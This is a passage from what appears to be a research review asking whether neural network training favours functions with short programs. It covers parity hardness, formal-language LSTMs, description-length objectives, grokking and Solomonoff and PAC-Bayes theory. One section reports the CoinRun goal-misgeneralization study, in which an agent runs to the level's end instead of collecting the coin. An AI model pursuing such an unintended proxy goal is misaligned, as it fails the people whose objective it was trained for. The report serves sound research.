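One of their tasks was to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. At the training step when the network first did as well as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's information about the labels. A random classifier with the same amount of information about the labels would have explained only 31%. The network and the linear classifier therefore gave largely the same answers on these images, though the network's boundary between classes may not have been linear.

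The part that the linear classifier explained stayed roughly constant as training continued, even after the network had fitted every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues then repeated the comparison for an 18-layer network, replacing the linear classifier with smaller image networks of two, four and six layers. These also explained the larger network's early progress, and the deeper ones reached their limits later, although the stages overlapped more. For the six-layer network the share was 72%, compared with 40% for a random classifier of the same accuracy.

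Nakkiran and colleagues used the number of layers as a stand-in for complexity. They say the right measure is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and the starting weights. Their result is therefore evidence that networks learn functions in a particular order, but it doesn't identify a general quantity that increases during training.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, studied the statistics of the data. For images, the simplest are the average value of each pixel and the covariances between pairs of pixels. They trained classifiers on ordinary images and tested them on edited ones. For example, they made the smallest changes to pictures of aeroplanes that would give them the same averages and covariances as pictures of trucks. A network that relies on these statistics should classify the edited aeroplanes as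 trucks.

Early in training, networks often assigned the edited images to the new class. On CIFAR-10, one architecture did so for more than 40% of them after about 1,000 of its 65,536 training steps, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Later the networks became much less sensitive to these statistics, and the share often fell below 10%. Model size made very little difference.

The corresponding statistics for text are the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) and of short token sequences. Belrose and colleagues generated artificial text that matched only these frequencies and used it to test the Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at many points in training. On text that matched the frequencies of single tokens or pairs, the models' loss reached a low point after 64 to 256 training steps and then rose until about step 1,000.

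After that it fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall to in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a text to predict the rest. In the 12-billion-parameter model, predictions began to improve over the course of each text at around the same stage of training as this second fall. This evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a model can return to predicting simple statistics well by a different method.

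These results are compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that a network retains its early linear pattern. Nakkiran and colleagues tested on ordinary images, where a network can keep giving the linear classifier's correct answers while getting them from other features. Belrose and colleagues edited images so that the simple statistics pointed to one class and everything else to another. Only this kind of test shows which features the network relies on when they disagree.

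### When two features both work

If a pattern the network learns early gets some training examples wrong, the remaining error can lead the network to learn something more complex. The error may not have this effect when two features fit the training data equally well, as colour and shape do in the earlier example of blue and red things.

In the linearised setting, suppose two eigenfunctions have eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 over the full range of inputs but take the same values on every training example. The same error drives both, so each one's contribution to the output grows in proportion to its eigenvalue. Starting from zero, the first supplies 99% of the output by the time the network fits the training data perfectly, and the second supplies 1%. The error is then zero, so further training doesn't change these shares. In this example, the eigenfunction that the network learns faster also dominates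 at the end. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) call this kind of effect gradient starvation.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built synthetic data with two equally predictive features. A single threshold on the first feature separated the two classes. The second feature's values fell into several parallel bands, or slabs, that alternated between the classes. The networks used the first feature and ignored the second. Scrambling the first feature in the test data reduced accuracy to about chance, while scrambling the second made almost no difference.

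This happened even when the single-threshold feature had the smaller margin, meaning its two classes lay closer together. Using both features would have left more space between the examples and the boundary. The margin theorems don't rule out this result, because for deep networks they define the margin relative to the size of the parameters, not as a distance between inputs. Shah and colleagues got a similar result with pictures that stacked an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph. Either half alone determined the label, but the networks relied on the digit.

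For transformers, researchers have mostly studied sensitivity, which is low when changing one part of the input rarely changes the output. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time. With random weights, transformers were more strongly biased towards low sensitivity than LSTMs. During training, both learned low-sensitivity functions first, and the transformers also ended with less sensitive functions than the LSTMs did.

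Vasudeva and colleagues (2024) found in *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* that transformers also had lower sensitivity than several other architectures on image and language tasks. But low sensitivity isn't the same as a short program, as the parity example showed.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example of competing features in alignment research comes from reinforcement learning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, often without collecting the coin.

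"Go to the right-hand end" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward didn't favour either rule. The agent learned the first rule, but Langosco and colleagues had no independent measure of how simple either rule was for the network, so the result doesn't show that simplicity was the reason. It does show that a network can learn a skill well and apply it to an unintended goal. The problem largely disappeared when they moved the coin in only a few per cent of training episodes.

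### How the amount of data changes the winner

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will switch from one feature to another. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule p has a one-off cost L(p), the number of bits needed to describe the rule itself. It also has a cost c(p) for each example, which is higher when the rule predicts the labels less well. For N examples, the total is

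$$J(p) = L(p) + N\,c(p)$$

When there are few examples, the length of a rule's description matters most because it is counted only once, so a simple but inaccurate rule can win. The more accurate rule wins once there are many examples, even if it takes longer to describe.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to decide whether coloured handwritten digits were at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour did so 75% of the time. Specifying the correct labels therefore takes about 0.81 extra bits per image with colour alone and none with shape. If the shape rule took 900 more bits to describe (an invented figure), it would give the shorter total description after about 1,100 images. The networks did switch in this direction, relying on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was large.

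In another version, more data made the network rely on a less dependable feature. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so that shape could predict at most 85% of them, and added a small watermark to each image. The watermark and colour together determined the label exactly, but the network had to memorise 100 different patterns to use them. Networks relied most on shape with a medium amount of data and switched to the watermark with more. A network that depends on the watermark can fail on new images with different watermarks. More training data can therefore move a network towards or away from a shortcut, depending on which feature best predicts the training labels.

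Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. They were also small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating the description lengths requires training many networks from scratch.

The formula also suggests why moving the coin worked. When two rules predict equally well, c(p) is the same for both, so the rule with the lower fixed term, L(p), wins for any N. Adding millions of levels with the coin at the right-hand end wouldn't change that. But if the coin lies elsewhere in even a few per cent of levels, "go right" makes mistakes. The penalty for them grows with every batch of new levels and can eventually outweigh the fixed difference in L(p). This is only an analogy, since Marty and colleagues studied labelled images, whereas a reinforcement-learning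 agent influences its own training data.

Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) by training networks on data in which only one feature is informative, and adding up the extra loss on new examples until the network has learned that feature. A rule is "simple" in this sense if the network can learn it from few examples. L(p) isn't the length of the shortest program for the rule, so a rule with a very short program would still count as complex if the network needed a great many examples to learn it. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it will use when several are available.

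Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, because the model has already learned much of the structure those features depend on. If so, a pretrained model might learn a complex rule from far fewer examples than a new network would need, and the order in which small networks learn features from scratch may not predict which rule a language model learns in fine-tuning.

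## Does training find the short program when there is one?

For some tasks we know a very short program that is always correct, so we can check whether gradient training finds it. Networks usually solve small versions of these tasks. On larger versions, training often makes no progress, or ends with a rule that fits the training data but fails on longer or rarer inputs.

A network can miss the short program in three ways. Its architecture may be unable to represent the program, as a single perceptron can't compute the parity of two inputs. The architecture may be able to represent it, but training never finds suitable weights. Or training may be able to reach suitable weights, but the training objective may favor others, so that a network that starts with a perfect solution drifts away from it. The remedies are, respectively, a new architecture, a better search and a new training objective.

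### The parity of a hidden subset

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) picked a random subset of the d input bits and trained a network to output that subset's parity. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, which is enough to represent the parity of any subset. Learning got harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

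The program for this task is one line of code plus 30 bits to specify the subset, while the truth table has about a billion entries. Gaussian elimination can easily find the subset without gradients. It treats each labelled example as a linear equation and normally needs slightly more than 30 examples.

To see why gradient descent fails, write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a subset S is the product of its bits, h_S(x). If the loss L is half the average squared error, the gradient for a parameter θ is

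$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)] - \mathbb{E}[h_S(x)\,g(x)], \qquad g(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta}$$

where f is the network's output and E is the average over all inputs. The first term is the same for every subset. All the information about S is therefore in the second term, the correlation between g and the target parity.

There are 2^d parities, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squared correlations of g with all the parities therefore add up to a fixed total, the average of g², and the average squared correlation is that total divided by 2^d. With 30 bits, the typical correlation is about 1/33,000 of the typical size of g. A batch of B examples estimates it with an error of about 1/√B on the same scale, so a single step needs a batch of about a billion examples, roughly the number of possible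 inputs, for the signal to match the noise.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for every architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't make the gradient more informative. But the bound for parities assumes uniformly random inputs. If each bit is instead +1 with probability 0.9, the label of a ten-bit parity has a correlation (the average of their product) of 0.8⁹, or about 0.13, with a relevant bit and 0.8¹¹, or about 0.09, with an irrelevant one. The gradient can then reveal which bits matter, although the program for the parity hasn't changed. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) gives a more general bound that depends on how spread out the inputs are, and applies it to high-frequency functions and to a problem from cryptography.

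### Few relevant bits, or all of them

Training finds parities of a few bits. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on inputs of 10 to 30 bits, where the parity depended on two to four of the bits. With a suitable learning rate, nearly every combination of architecture, batch size and starting weights reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs.

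With four relevant bits among 30, there are only 27,405 possible subsets instead of a billion, so the signal in the gradient is much larger. The loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that SGD makes progress during the flat stretch rather than searching at random. The average gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits, and training gradually amplifies the difference until it affects the loss.

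The number of training steps needed grows steeply with the number of relevant bits, k. With a constant level of noise, gradient descent on any architecture needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n raised to some multiple of k, where n is the number of input bits. The obstacle is computation, since about 15 examples contain enough information to identify four relevant bits among 30.

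For a random subset, a preference for short programs would predict a similar pattern. Raising the number of relevant bits from four to 15 multiplies the number of possible subsets by about 5,700, so specifying one adds about 12 bits to the program and divides the parity's weight in the Solomonoff prior by about 5,700. The parity of all 30 inputs distinguishes the two explanations. Its program is shorter than the program for most four-bit parities because it doesn't have to specify a subset, but gradient methods struggle with it as much as with other large parities.

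A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of k bits with k + 1 units. But *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that gradient descent with some added noise, starting from standard random weights, makes almost no progress towards learning this parity unless the number of steps is exponential in k. For almost every setting of a unit's weights, the correlation between its on-off pattern and the parity is exponentially small, so the gradient is tiny and the weights change mostly at random. The proof uses a simplified loss, and with ordinary settings it applies only when k is in the hundreds or more, while in experiments training already fails at much smaller k.

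Other networks can do better. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM, which reads the bits one at a time, can learn the parity of all its inputs. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that an uninformative average gradient doesn't prove that SGD must fail, because the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual examples. According to Shoshani and Shamir, a sufficiently contrived architecture and choice of starting weights can make SGD carry out Gaussian elimination. These exceptions to the failure of gradient training depend on the design of the network rather than on the length of the program.

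### Parity in current experiments

The most recent experiments, in *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026), compare transformers with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain layered networks of the earlier sections. About half of the input bits were relevant, and Paren trained both kinds of network with Adam or AdamW.

With 8,000 training examples, both networks learned parities on 16 input bits perfectly. This is good evidence of a bias towards structure, because the training set left open the labels of at least 57,536 of the 65,536 possible inputs, and the networks could have fitted the examples with any of at least 2^57,536 functions.

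On larger inputs the two architectures behaved differently. With ten times as much data, the MLP could learn parities on 22 bits. The transformer did worse with more data if the number of training steps stayed at 10,000. These are its accuracies for 18 bits:

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | Steps in proportion to data: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
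| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the labels. With 80,000 examples, it needed 100,000 steps to learn anything, but then it learned the parity perfectly. It therefore failed at 10,000 steps because it had not found the rule in time. On 22 bits, it reached only 70.2% accuracy on new inputs, even with 240,000 examples and 300,000 steps.

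Paren also tested whether networks find a perfect rule when weaker ones are available. Each input contained five small parities that each predicted the label 60% of the time, and one larger parity that always predicted it. A vote among the five small parities is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both the MLP and the transformer generally failed to use the larger parity once it had ten or more bits. When every batch contained new examples, the MLP improved, but the transformer often did worse.

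Transformers handled noisy labels better than MLPs did, but large parities worse. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and used different learning rates and regularisation. All the networks were small by current standards.

### Counting a's and b's

The parity results don't show whether training would keep a short program if the network had one. To test this, researchers can build a perfect network by hand and compare its loss with that of trained networks.

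Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, tested this on strings of n a's followed by n b's, written aⁿbⁿ. A program can recognise these strings by counting up at each a and down at each b. Lan et al. built an LSTM with three memory cells that counts this way and is correct for any n, then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations of data, starting weights and regularisation.

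The longest training string had n = 21. The best trained network had learned to count, but imprecisely. It was correct up to n = 72, and at n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b missing.

The two networks had nearly the same prediction loss, about 0.358 per symbol. In the distribution that generated the data, a string with n of 73 or more appears about once in 200 billion draws, so mistakes on such strings hardly affect the loss. A network trained without early stopping or regularisation got a loss of 0.357, slightly lower than the perfect network's, by fitting chance patterns in the training sample.

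Standard regularisation made things worse for the perfect network. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 the sum of their squares. Lan and colleagues compared these with a minimum description length (MDL) objective, which adds the number of bits needed to write down the network to the number needed to encode the data with its help. For each objective, they recorded the lowest value in a region around each network:

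| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss + L1 (coefficient 0.1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| Prediction loss + L2 (coefficient 0.1) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The hand-built network uses weights of 127 or more to hold the LSTM's gates fully open or shut, so that the count doesn't leak. A weight of 127 adds 16,129 to the L2 sum, while a weight of 0.337 adds about 0.11. But 127 has the shorter description. The coding scheme that Lan and colleagues use writes weights as fractions, and it takes about 19 bits for 127 and about 41 for 337/1000.

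The analysis covered only slices of parameter space near the two networks, so it can't rule out a perfect network with small weights somewhere else. A coefficient of 0.1 is also strong here, since the penalties are far larger than the prediction loss. But even without any penalty, the perfect network isn't the minimum of the training loss.

### Starting from the perfect solution

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started training from perfect or near-perfect networks for six artificial languages, and could run gradient descent on three of them. In every case, gradient descent moved the network away from the starting solution and made it slightly or noticeably worse on new strings. For matched parentheses, the network's loss on new strings started 0.8% above the theoretical minimum. After training, it was 1.0%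 above without regularisation, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2.

This is the clearest example of training that doesn't prefer a short solution even when it starts from one. The drift without regularisation is small, though, and the L1 and L2 runs used a coefficient of 1, which is very strong regularisation. Abudy and colleagues also report that the description length of the weights grew from 148 bits to nearly 5,000. Much of that increase may have little to do with what the network computes, because even a tiny gradient step turns a round number into one with many decimal places.

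Gradient descent can't optimise the description-length objective, which isn't differentiable, so the experiments used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the better ones. For a small fragment of English, the selected networks were 2.0% above the theoretical minimum with the description-length objective, 12.6% with L1, 21.0% with L2 and 39.4% without regularisation. The description-length objective also cut the hand-built network for this task from 870 bits to 414.

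The genetic algorithm started with a copy of the perfect network, but evolution can also succeed without one. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) evolved small networks for aⁿbⁿ and several other languages and proved that many of them were correct for inputs of any length.

Gradient descent might find such solutions too if it had a differentiable version of the objective. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, constructed one for transformers. They proved that, as the model's size and running time grow, the best achievable value approaches the optimal compression of the data, up to a constant. They then tested it on parity, using a compiler to produce weights for a correct solution:

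| Starting weights | Objective | Description of the model | Accuracy on new, longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ordinary prediction loss | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | description length | 2.8 million bits | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | description length | 870 bits | 100% |

All three fitted the training data perfectly. The new objective strongly favoured the hand-set solution, but training from random weights ended about three thousand times higher in bits than that solution. The transformer can represent the short program and the objective rewards it, but gradient descent doesn't find it, so the objective's preference can't explain the failure.

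### Longer inputs than in training

Transformers sometimes extrapolate to much longer inputs. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to count from one number to another, with sequences of up to 50 numbers. It then counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. Their transformers did not extrapolate this way on ordinary addition or parity.

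Zhou and colleagues explain the difference with RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. Each line compiles into at most one layer, and the language has no loops or branches. They conjecture that a transformer is likely to extrapolate if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can represent the correct rule for inputs of every length.
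2. The rule has a simple RASP-L program.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

Zhou and colleagues suggest, as a toy model, that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. This resembles the Solomonoff prior, but the choice of language makes a big difference. Parity takes one line of Python with a loop over the inputs, but they couldn't write a simple RASP-L program for it. The invariance theorem doesn't limit how much program lengths can differ between the two languages, because it covers only universal languages and a fixed-depth transformer isn't universal. For example, no fixed-depth transformer, however large, can compute a next symbol that takes n³ steps for an input of length n.

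The conjecture made useful predictions. When Zhou and colleagues changed the input format and let the model write down intermediate steps, simple RASP-L programs could solve parity and addition, and transformers then extrapolated on both. In another test, RASP-L correctly predicted the transformer's behaviour where a rival measure of simplicity, polynomial degree, didn't. But Zhou and colleagues classified a task as hard when they couldn't write a simple program for it, and someone else might find one. They also don't claim that the trained weights implement the RASP-L program.

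Later work supports the view that the architecture determines which programs are easy to learn. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) studies transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer problems. In this architecture, parity, addition and copying have short programs that repeat one step, and the looped transformers extrapolated better than the alternatives tested. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) is more sceptical that short programs are easy to learn. It predicts that a large transformer with random weights will mix many computations together chaotically, so a short RASP program won't necessarily be easy to find, although a small transformer might have a reasonable chance of stumbling on it.

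### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Newtonian gravity is a more natural example of a short program. The law takes one line to write, and a simple loop can compute a planet's path from it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits and tested whether it had learned the law.

They reasoned that the way a model extrapolates from a little new data reveals its underlying assumptions, so they trained the orbit model further on a small number of force vectors and looked at the forces it predicted elsewhere. A model that relies on Newtonian mechanics should get these right. The transformer predicted trajectories very accurately, but an automated search for a formula that matched its force predictions produced a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the model was about the size of GPT-2 and had up to 20 billion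 tokens of training data, and that the reason for the failure remained unclear.

The experiment shows that accurate predictions don't imply that a model has learned the algorithm a physicist would write down. The model could still have learned a short program for orbits. For example, it could use Kepler's ellipses, which describe a single planet's path compactly without representing forces. The probe also measures the model's behavior after further training, so the result depends partly on how easily the model's internal signals can be turned into force vectors.

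### Grokking

Modular addition is the best evidence for the idea that training replaces a long description with a short rule. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, having seen only part of the addition table. A small transformer first memorises its training examples and does badly on the rest. Long after it has reached 100% training accuracy, it starts to get the other sums right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

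*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) builds on work by Nanda and colleagues, who identified the algorithm that a network had learned for addition. The network represents numbers as positions on circles and adds them by rotation. This general circuit kept developing long after the network had memorised the training set, so the late jump in test accuracy came at the end of a gradual process.

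Varma and colleagues explain the switch from memorising to generalising by the size of the weights each circuit needs. Training learns the memorising circuit faster, but that circuit needs larger weights than the general one to give equally confident answers, so weight decay gradually shifts the network towards the general circuit.

Which circuit has the smaller weight norm depends on the amount of data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit needs a squared weight norm of 500 however many examples there are, while the memorising circuit needs 1 more for each example. The memorising circuit then has the smaller squared weight norm only when there are fewer than 500 examples. Marty and colleagues' description-length formula has the same trade-off.

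Varma and colleagues tested four predictions on one-layer transformers trained with AdamW. They confirmed that the general circuit's efficiency doesn't depend on training set size, while the memorising circuit's efficiency falls as the set grows. They also continued training networks that had already generalised, but on less data. Below a critical amount of data, the networks went back to memorising, an effect they call ungrokking. As predicted, the strength of weight decay didn't affect the final test accuracy. Near the critical amount, some networks generalised late but only partly.

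These results are strong evidence that training can favour a general rule over memorisation, even when memorisation comes first and already fits the data. A preference for short programs and a preference for small weight norm would both predict a switch to the general rule as the data grow, so the switch alone can't show which is responsible. The efficiency measurements support weight norm, and the aⁿbⁿ experiment shows how the two preferences can conflict. The rules for modular addition and aⁿbⁿ each take only a line or two of Python. The modular addition rule needs less weight than memorisation once there are enough examples, but the aⁿbⁿ rule needs very large weights in the hand-built LSTM, so a penalty on large weights works against it.

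## Does the evidence add up to a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity?

The evidence does not show that gradient training prefers functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. Small ReLU networks favour functions whose truth tables compress well, and training often preserves that preference. Getting from this finding to a preference for the shortest program takes several more steps, and the theories that might supply them concern idealised learners or specially designed training objectives.

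### The case for yes

Mingard and colleagues make the strongest case. They combine the simplicity-bias bound with three findings: their network's prior falls steeply enough with complexity to cancel the growth in the number of functions, weakening this preference for simplicity hurts performance on simple targets, and trained networks behave much like random samples that fit the data. They conclude that networks have a bias towards "(Kolmogorov) simple functions" and that this bias is a key to the networks' success.

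The choice of compressor doesn't seem critical, since other complexity measures gave similar results. A further argument suggests that the result isn't peculiar to one small network. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can express every function, adding parameters shouldn't change the prior much, because the number of parameters affects the simplicity-bias bound only through the constants a and b.

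If all this held for true Kolmogorov complexity, we could expect that, of two functions that fit the training data, training would more often find the one that can be computed by a shorter program.

### A ceiling without a floor

Because the bound is only an upper limit, it allows a simple function to have very low probability. Suppose there are only four functions and the limit is 2 to the power of −K + 1:

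| Function | Shortest program | Limit | First prior | Second prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 2 bits | 1/2 | 1/4 | one in a billion |
| C | 3 bits | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| D | 3 bits | 1/4 | 1/8 | just under 1/4 |

Both priors obey the bound. Suppose the training data rule out A, and we sample from the functions that remain. We get B, which has the shortest program of the three, half the time under the first prior and about once in 500 million draws under the second.

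The Solomonoff prior can't give a simple function a very low probability, because it has a lower bound as well as an upper one: a function's probability is at least 2 to the power of minus the length of its shortest program. The lower bound exists because a universal machine can run every program. A network's parameters aren't programs for a universal machine, so the derivation for networks gives only the upper bound. In the extreme case, a simple function can have zero probability. A single perceptron can't compute parity, for example, even though parity has a very short program, and a probability of zero satisfies any upper bound.

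Simple but improbable outputs are common in other systems that obey the bound. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) describes them as a weakness when the bound is used to predict probabilities. In *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis explain them as simple patterns that are hard for a particular map to generate, and note that such patterns are easy to construct for RNA folding.

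We can still treat the limit as an estimate of the actual probability, as *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) describes. This works reasonably well for randomly drawn outputs, since most of them have a probability close to the limit. It doesn't work for a function that we chose in advance for its short program.

### What the experiments could measure

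Experiments might show that networks have a floor even though the theorem doesn't provide one, but counting can only measure the probability of functions that turn up. With ten billion draws, we can measure probabilities down to about 10⁻¹⁰, or 2⁻³³. If each extra bit of program length halved the probability, the experiment would cover a range of about 33 bits. An interpreter for one ordinary programming language written in another can take hundreds of bits, so the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that two reasonable languages give any two functions in that range the same order. More draws barely help, because each doubling of the sample adds only one bit to the range.

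In small networks, researchers can estimate probabilities directly by counting how often each function appears, but the differences in program length are too small to mean much. In larger networks, program lengths can differ by many thousands of bits, so the choice of language would matter less. But no function turns up twice in those networks, so researchers have to approximate the probabilities.

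The Lempel-Ziv proxy in the seven-input experiments also detects only one kind of regularity, repetition in the truth table. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their measures correlate but differ in which regularities they capture, and they leave open which measure best captures real-world regularity. Some correlation is unsurprising, since all the measures give constant functions low values and typical random tables high ones. Between these extremes, the measures can differ widely. Parity on 20 inputs has the highest possible sensitivity, yet Lempel-Ziv compression greatly shrinks its truth table when the inputs are listed in the usual order.

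### The constants

In the coding theorem, one extra bit of program length halves the limit. A count of Lempel-Ziv words doesn't convert to bits of program at a fixed rate, so the constant a has to set the rate. The default value of a puts the limit for the most complex tables near the average probability of a function. The line therefore has roughly the right end points for any proxy that ranks constant tables lowest and random-looking ones highest. The fit between those end points is evidence about the proxy, but it doesn't separately test how the proxy relates to program length.

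The choice of universal machine adds a second unknown. If a function's complexity differs by 300 bits between two machines, the weights they give it differ by a factor of about 10⁹⁰. Sterkenburg points out that for any two Solomonoff priors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. A claim that networks approximate "the" Solomonoff prior therefore leaves open which one, and the choice can affect the predictions.

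### Running time

A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation for each example. This limit hardly matters for a function of seven yes-or-no inputs, because a modest network can store all 128 answers. A function of 100 such inputs has about 10³⁰ answers, which is too many to store.

A one-page program could scramble its 100 input bits with one round of a cipher, repeat this 10¹⁸ times, and output the last bit. An ordinary network can't carry out that many repetitions, and there is presumably no shortcut. The Solomonoff prior ignores running time, so it gives this program the full weight that its short length implies, whereas a network that can't express the function gives it zero probability.

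A fairer comparison uses a bounded version of Kolmogorov complexity. Shaw and colleagues define it by considering only programs that stop within a set number of steps and stay within a memory limit. As the limits rise, the bounded complexity falls towards the ordinary one. For the scrambling function, the bounded complexity may be far higher than the ordinary one under a tight time limit, because the short program takes too many steps to qualify. Someone who argues from bounded complexity would have to say what the limits are for the network in question.

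### Simple in which language?

We can turn any prior over functions into a language in which its most probable functions have short descriptions. The codewords from the derivation of the bound do this, since more probable functions get shorter codewords. Random functions from the sine network that Teney and colleagues built look like white noise, so its code gives noise a shorter codeword than a smooth picture. Without specifying the language, then, we can say of every network that it "has a simplicity bias".

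Requiring a universal language doesn't solve the problem. Sterkenburg notes that for any computable prediction method, we can choose a universal machine and finite limits so that the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. He applies this point to Mingard and colleagues' network. He finds it interesting that its prior resembles the one behind a popular compression algorithm, but writes that the suggestion that this prior stands in for a universal one "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful".

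The comparison with Solomonoff is attractive partly because his method's predictions are guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1, whenever a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg traces this guarantee to the prior giving some weight to every computable process. We can write the same priors without referring to program length, and the guarantee still holds. He also shows that no computable method can have this guarantee. A real network therefore can't have it, however strongly it prefers compressible functions.

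Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem linking the simplicity of a single function to good performance on new data. They argue that researchers now invoke "simplicity" where they used to rely on a theorem.

Valle Pérez and colleagues do use a theorem, from a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes. It covers a learner that samples from the prior among functions that fit all m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the learner's expected error ε on new data satisfies

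$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

P(S) is the probability that a network with random parameters gets every training label right. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 MNIST images in two classes, the theorem bounds the error at 13.4%, and the measured error was 2.3%. The 13.4% bound implies that P(S) was roughly 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, whereas guessing each label by coin flip would get them all right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

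The formula has no term for complexity. A prior that favoured noisy functions would get an equally good guarantee on data that suited it. In the theorem, good performance comes from a match between the prior and the data, whether or not the matching functions are simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues similarly say that bounds of this type are tight only if the prior suits the data.

The experiments still show that ReLU networks favour truth tables that Lempel-Ziv compression shrinks when the inputs are listed in the usual order. This claim uses a specific description language, and it could have turned out false. The corresponding preference is much weaker in networks with some other kinds of unit.

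### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, might connect the geometry of parameter space to description length. It studies models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Around a solution, let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose average loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

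The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and parameters that don't affect the loss lower it. If the loss is p² + q², the settings of p and q with loss below ε fill a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just p², and q has no effect, they fill a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2.

For a Bayesian learner with n examples, the total weight of a region around a solution falls approximately as

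$$e^{-nL}\, n^{-\lambda}$$

where L is the loss at that solution. Suppose two regions fit equally well and have learning coefficients of 10 and 12. With 10,000 examples, the learner gives the first about 10,000² = 100 million times as much weight. The standard theorem assumes independent examples, a fixed model with more and more data, and a smooth kind of loss that excludes the kinks in ReLU units.

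This is a proven preference for something like a small effective number of parameters, not for short programs. The two linear functions of a hundred inputs from the section on theorems show the difference. One adds up all the inputs, and the other has a hundred random weights. In linear regression with independent inputs, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of weights at every solution, so it is 50 for both functions, although the first has a far shorter program.

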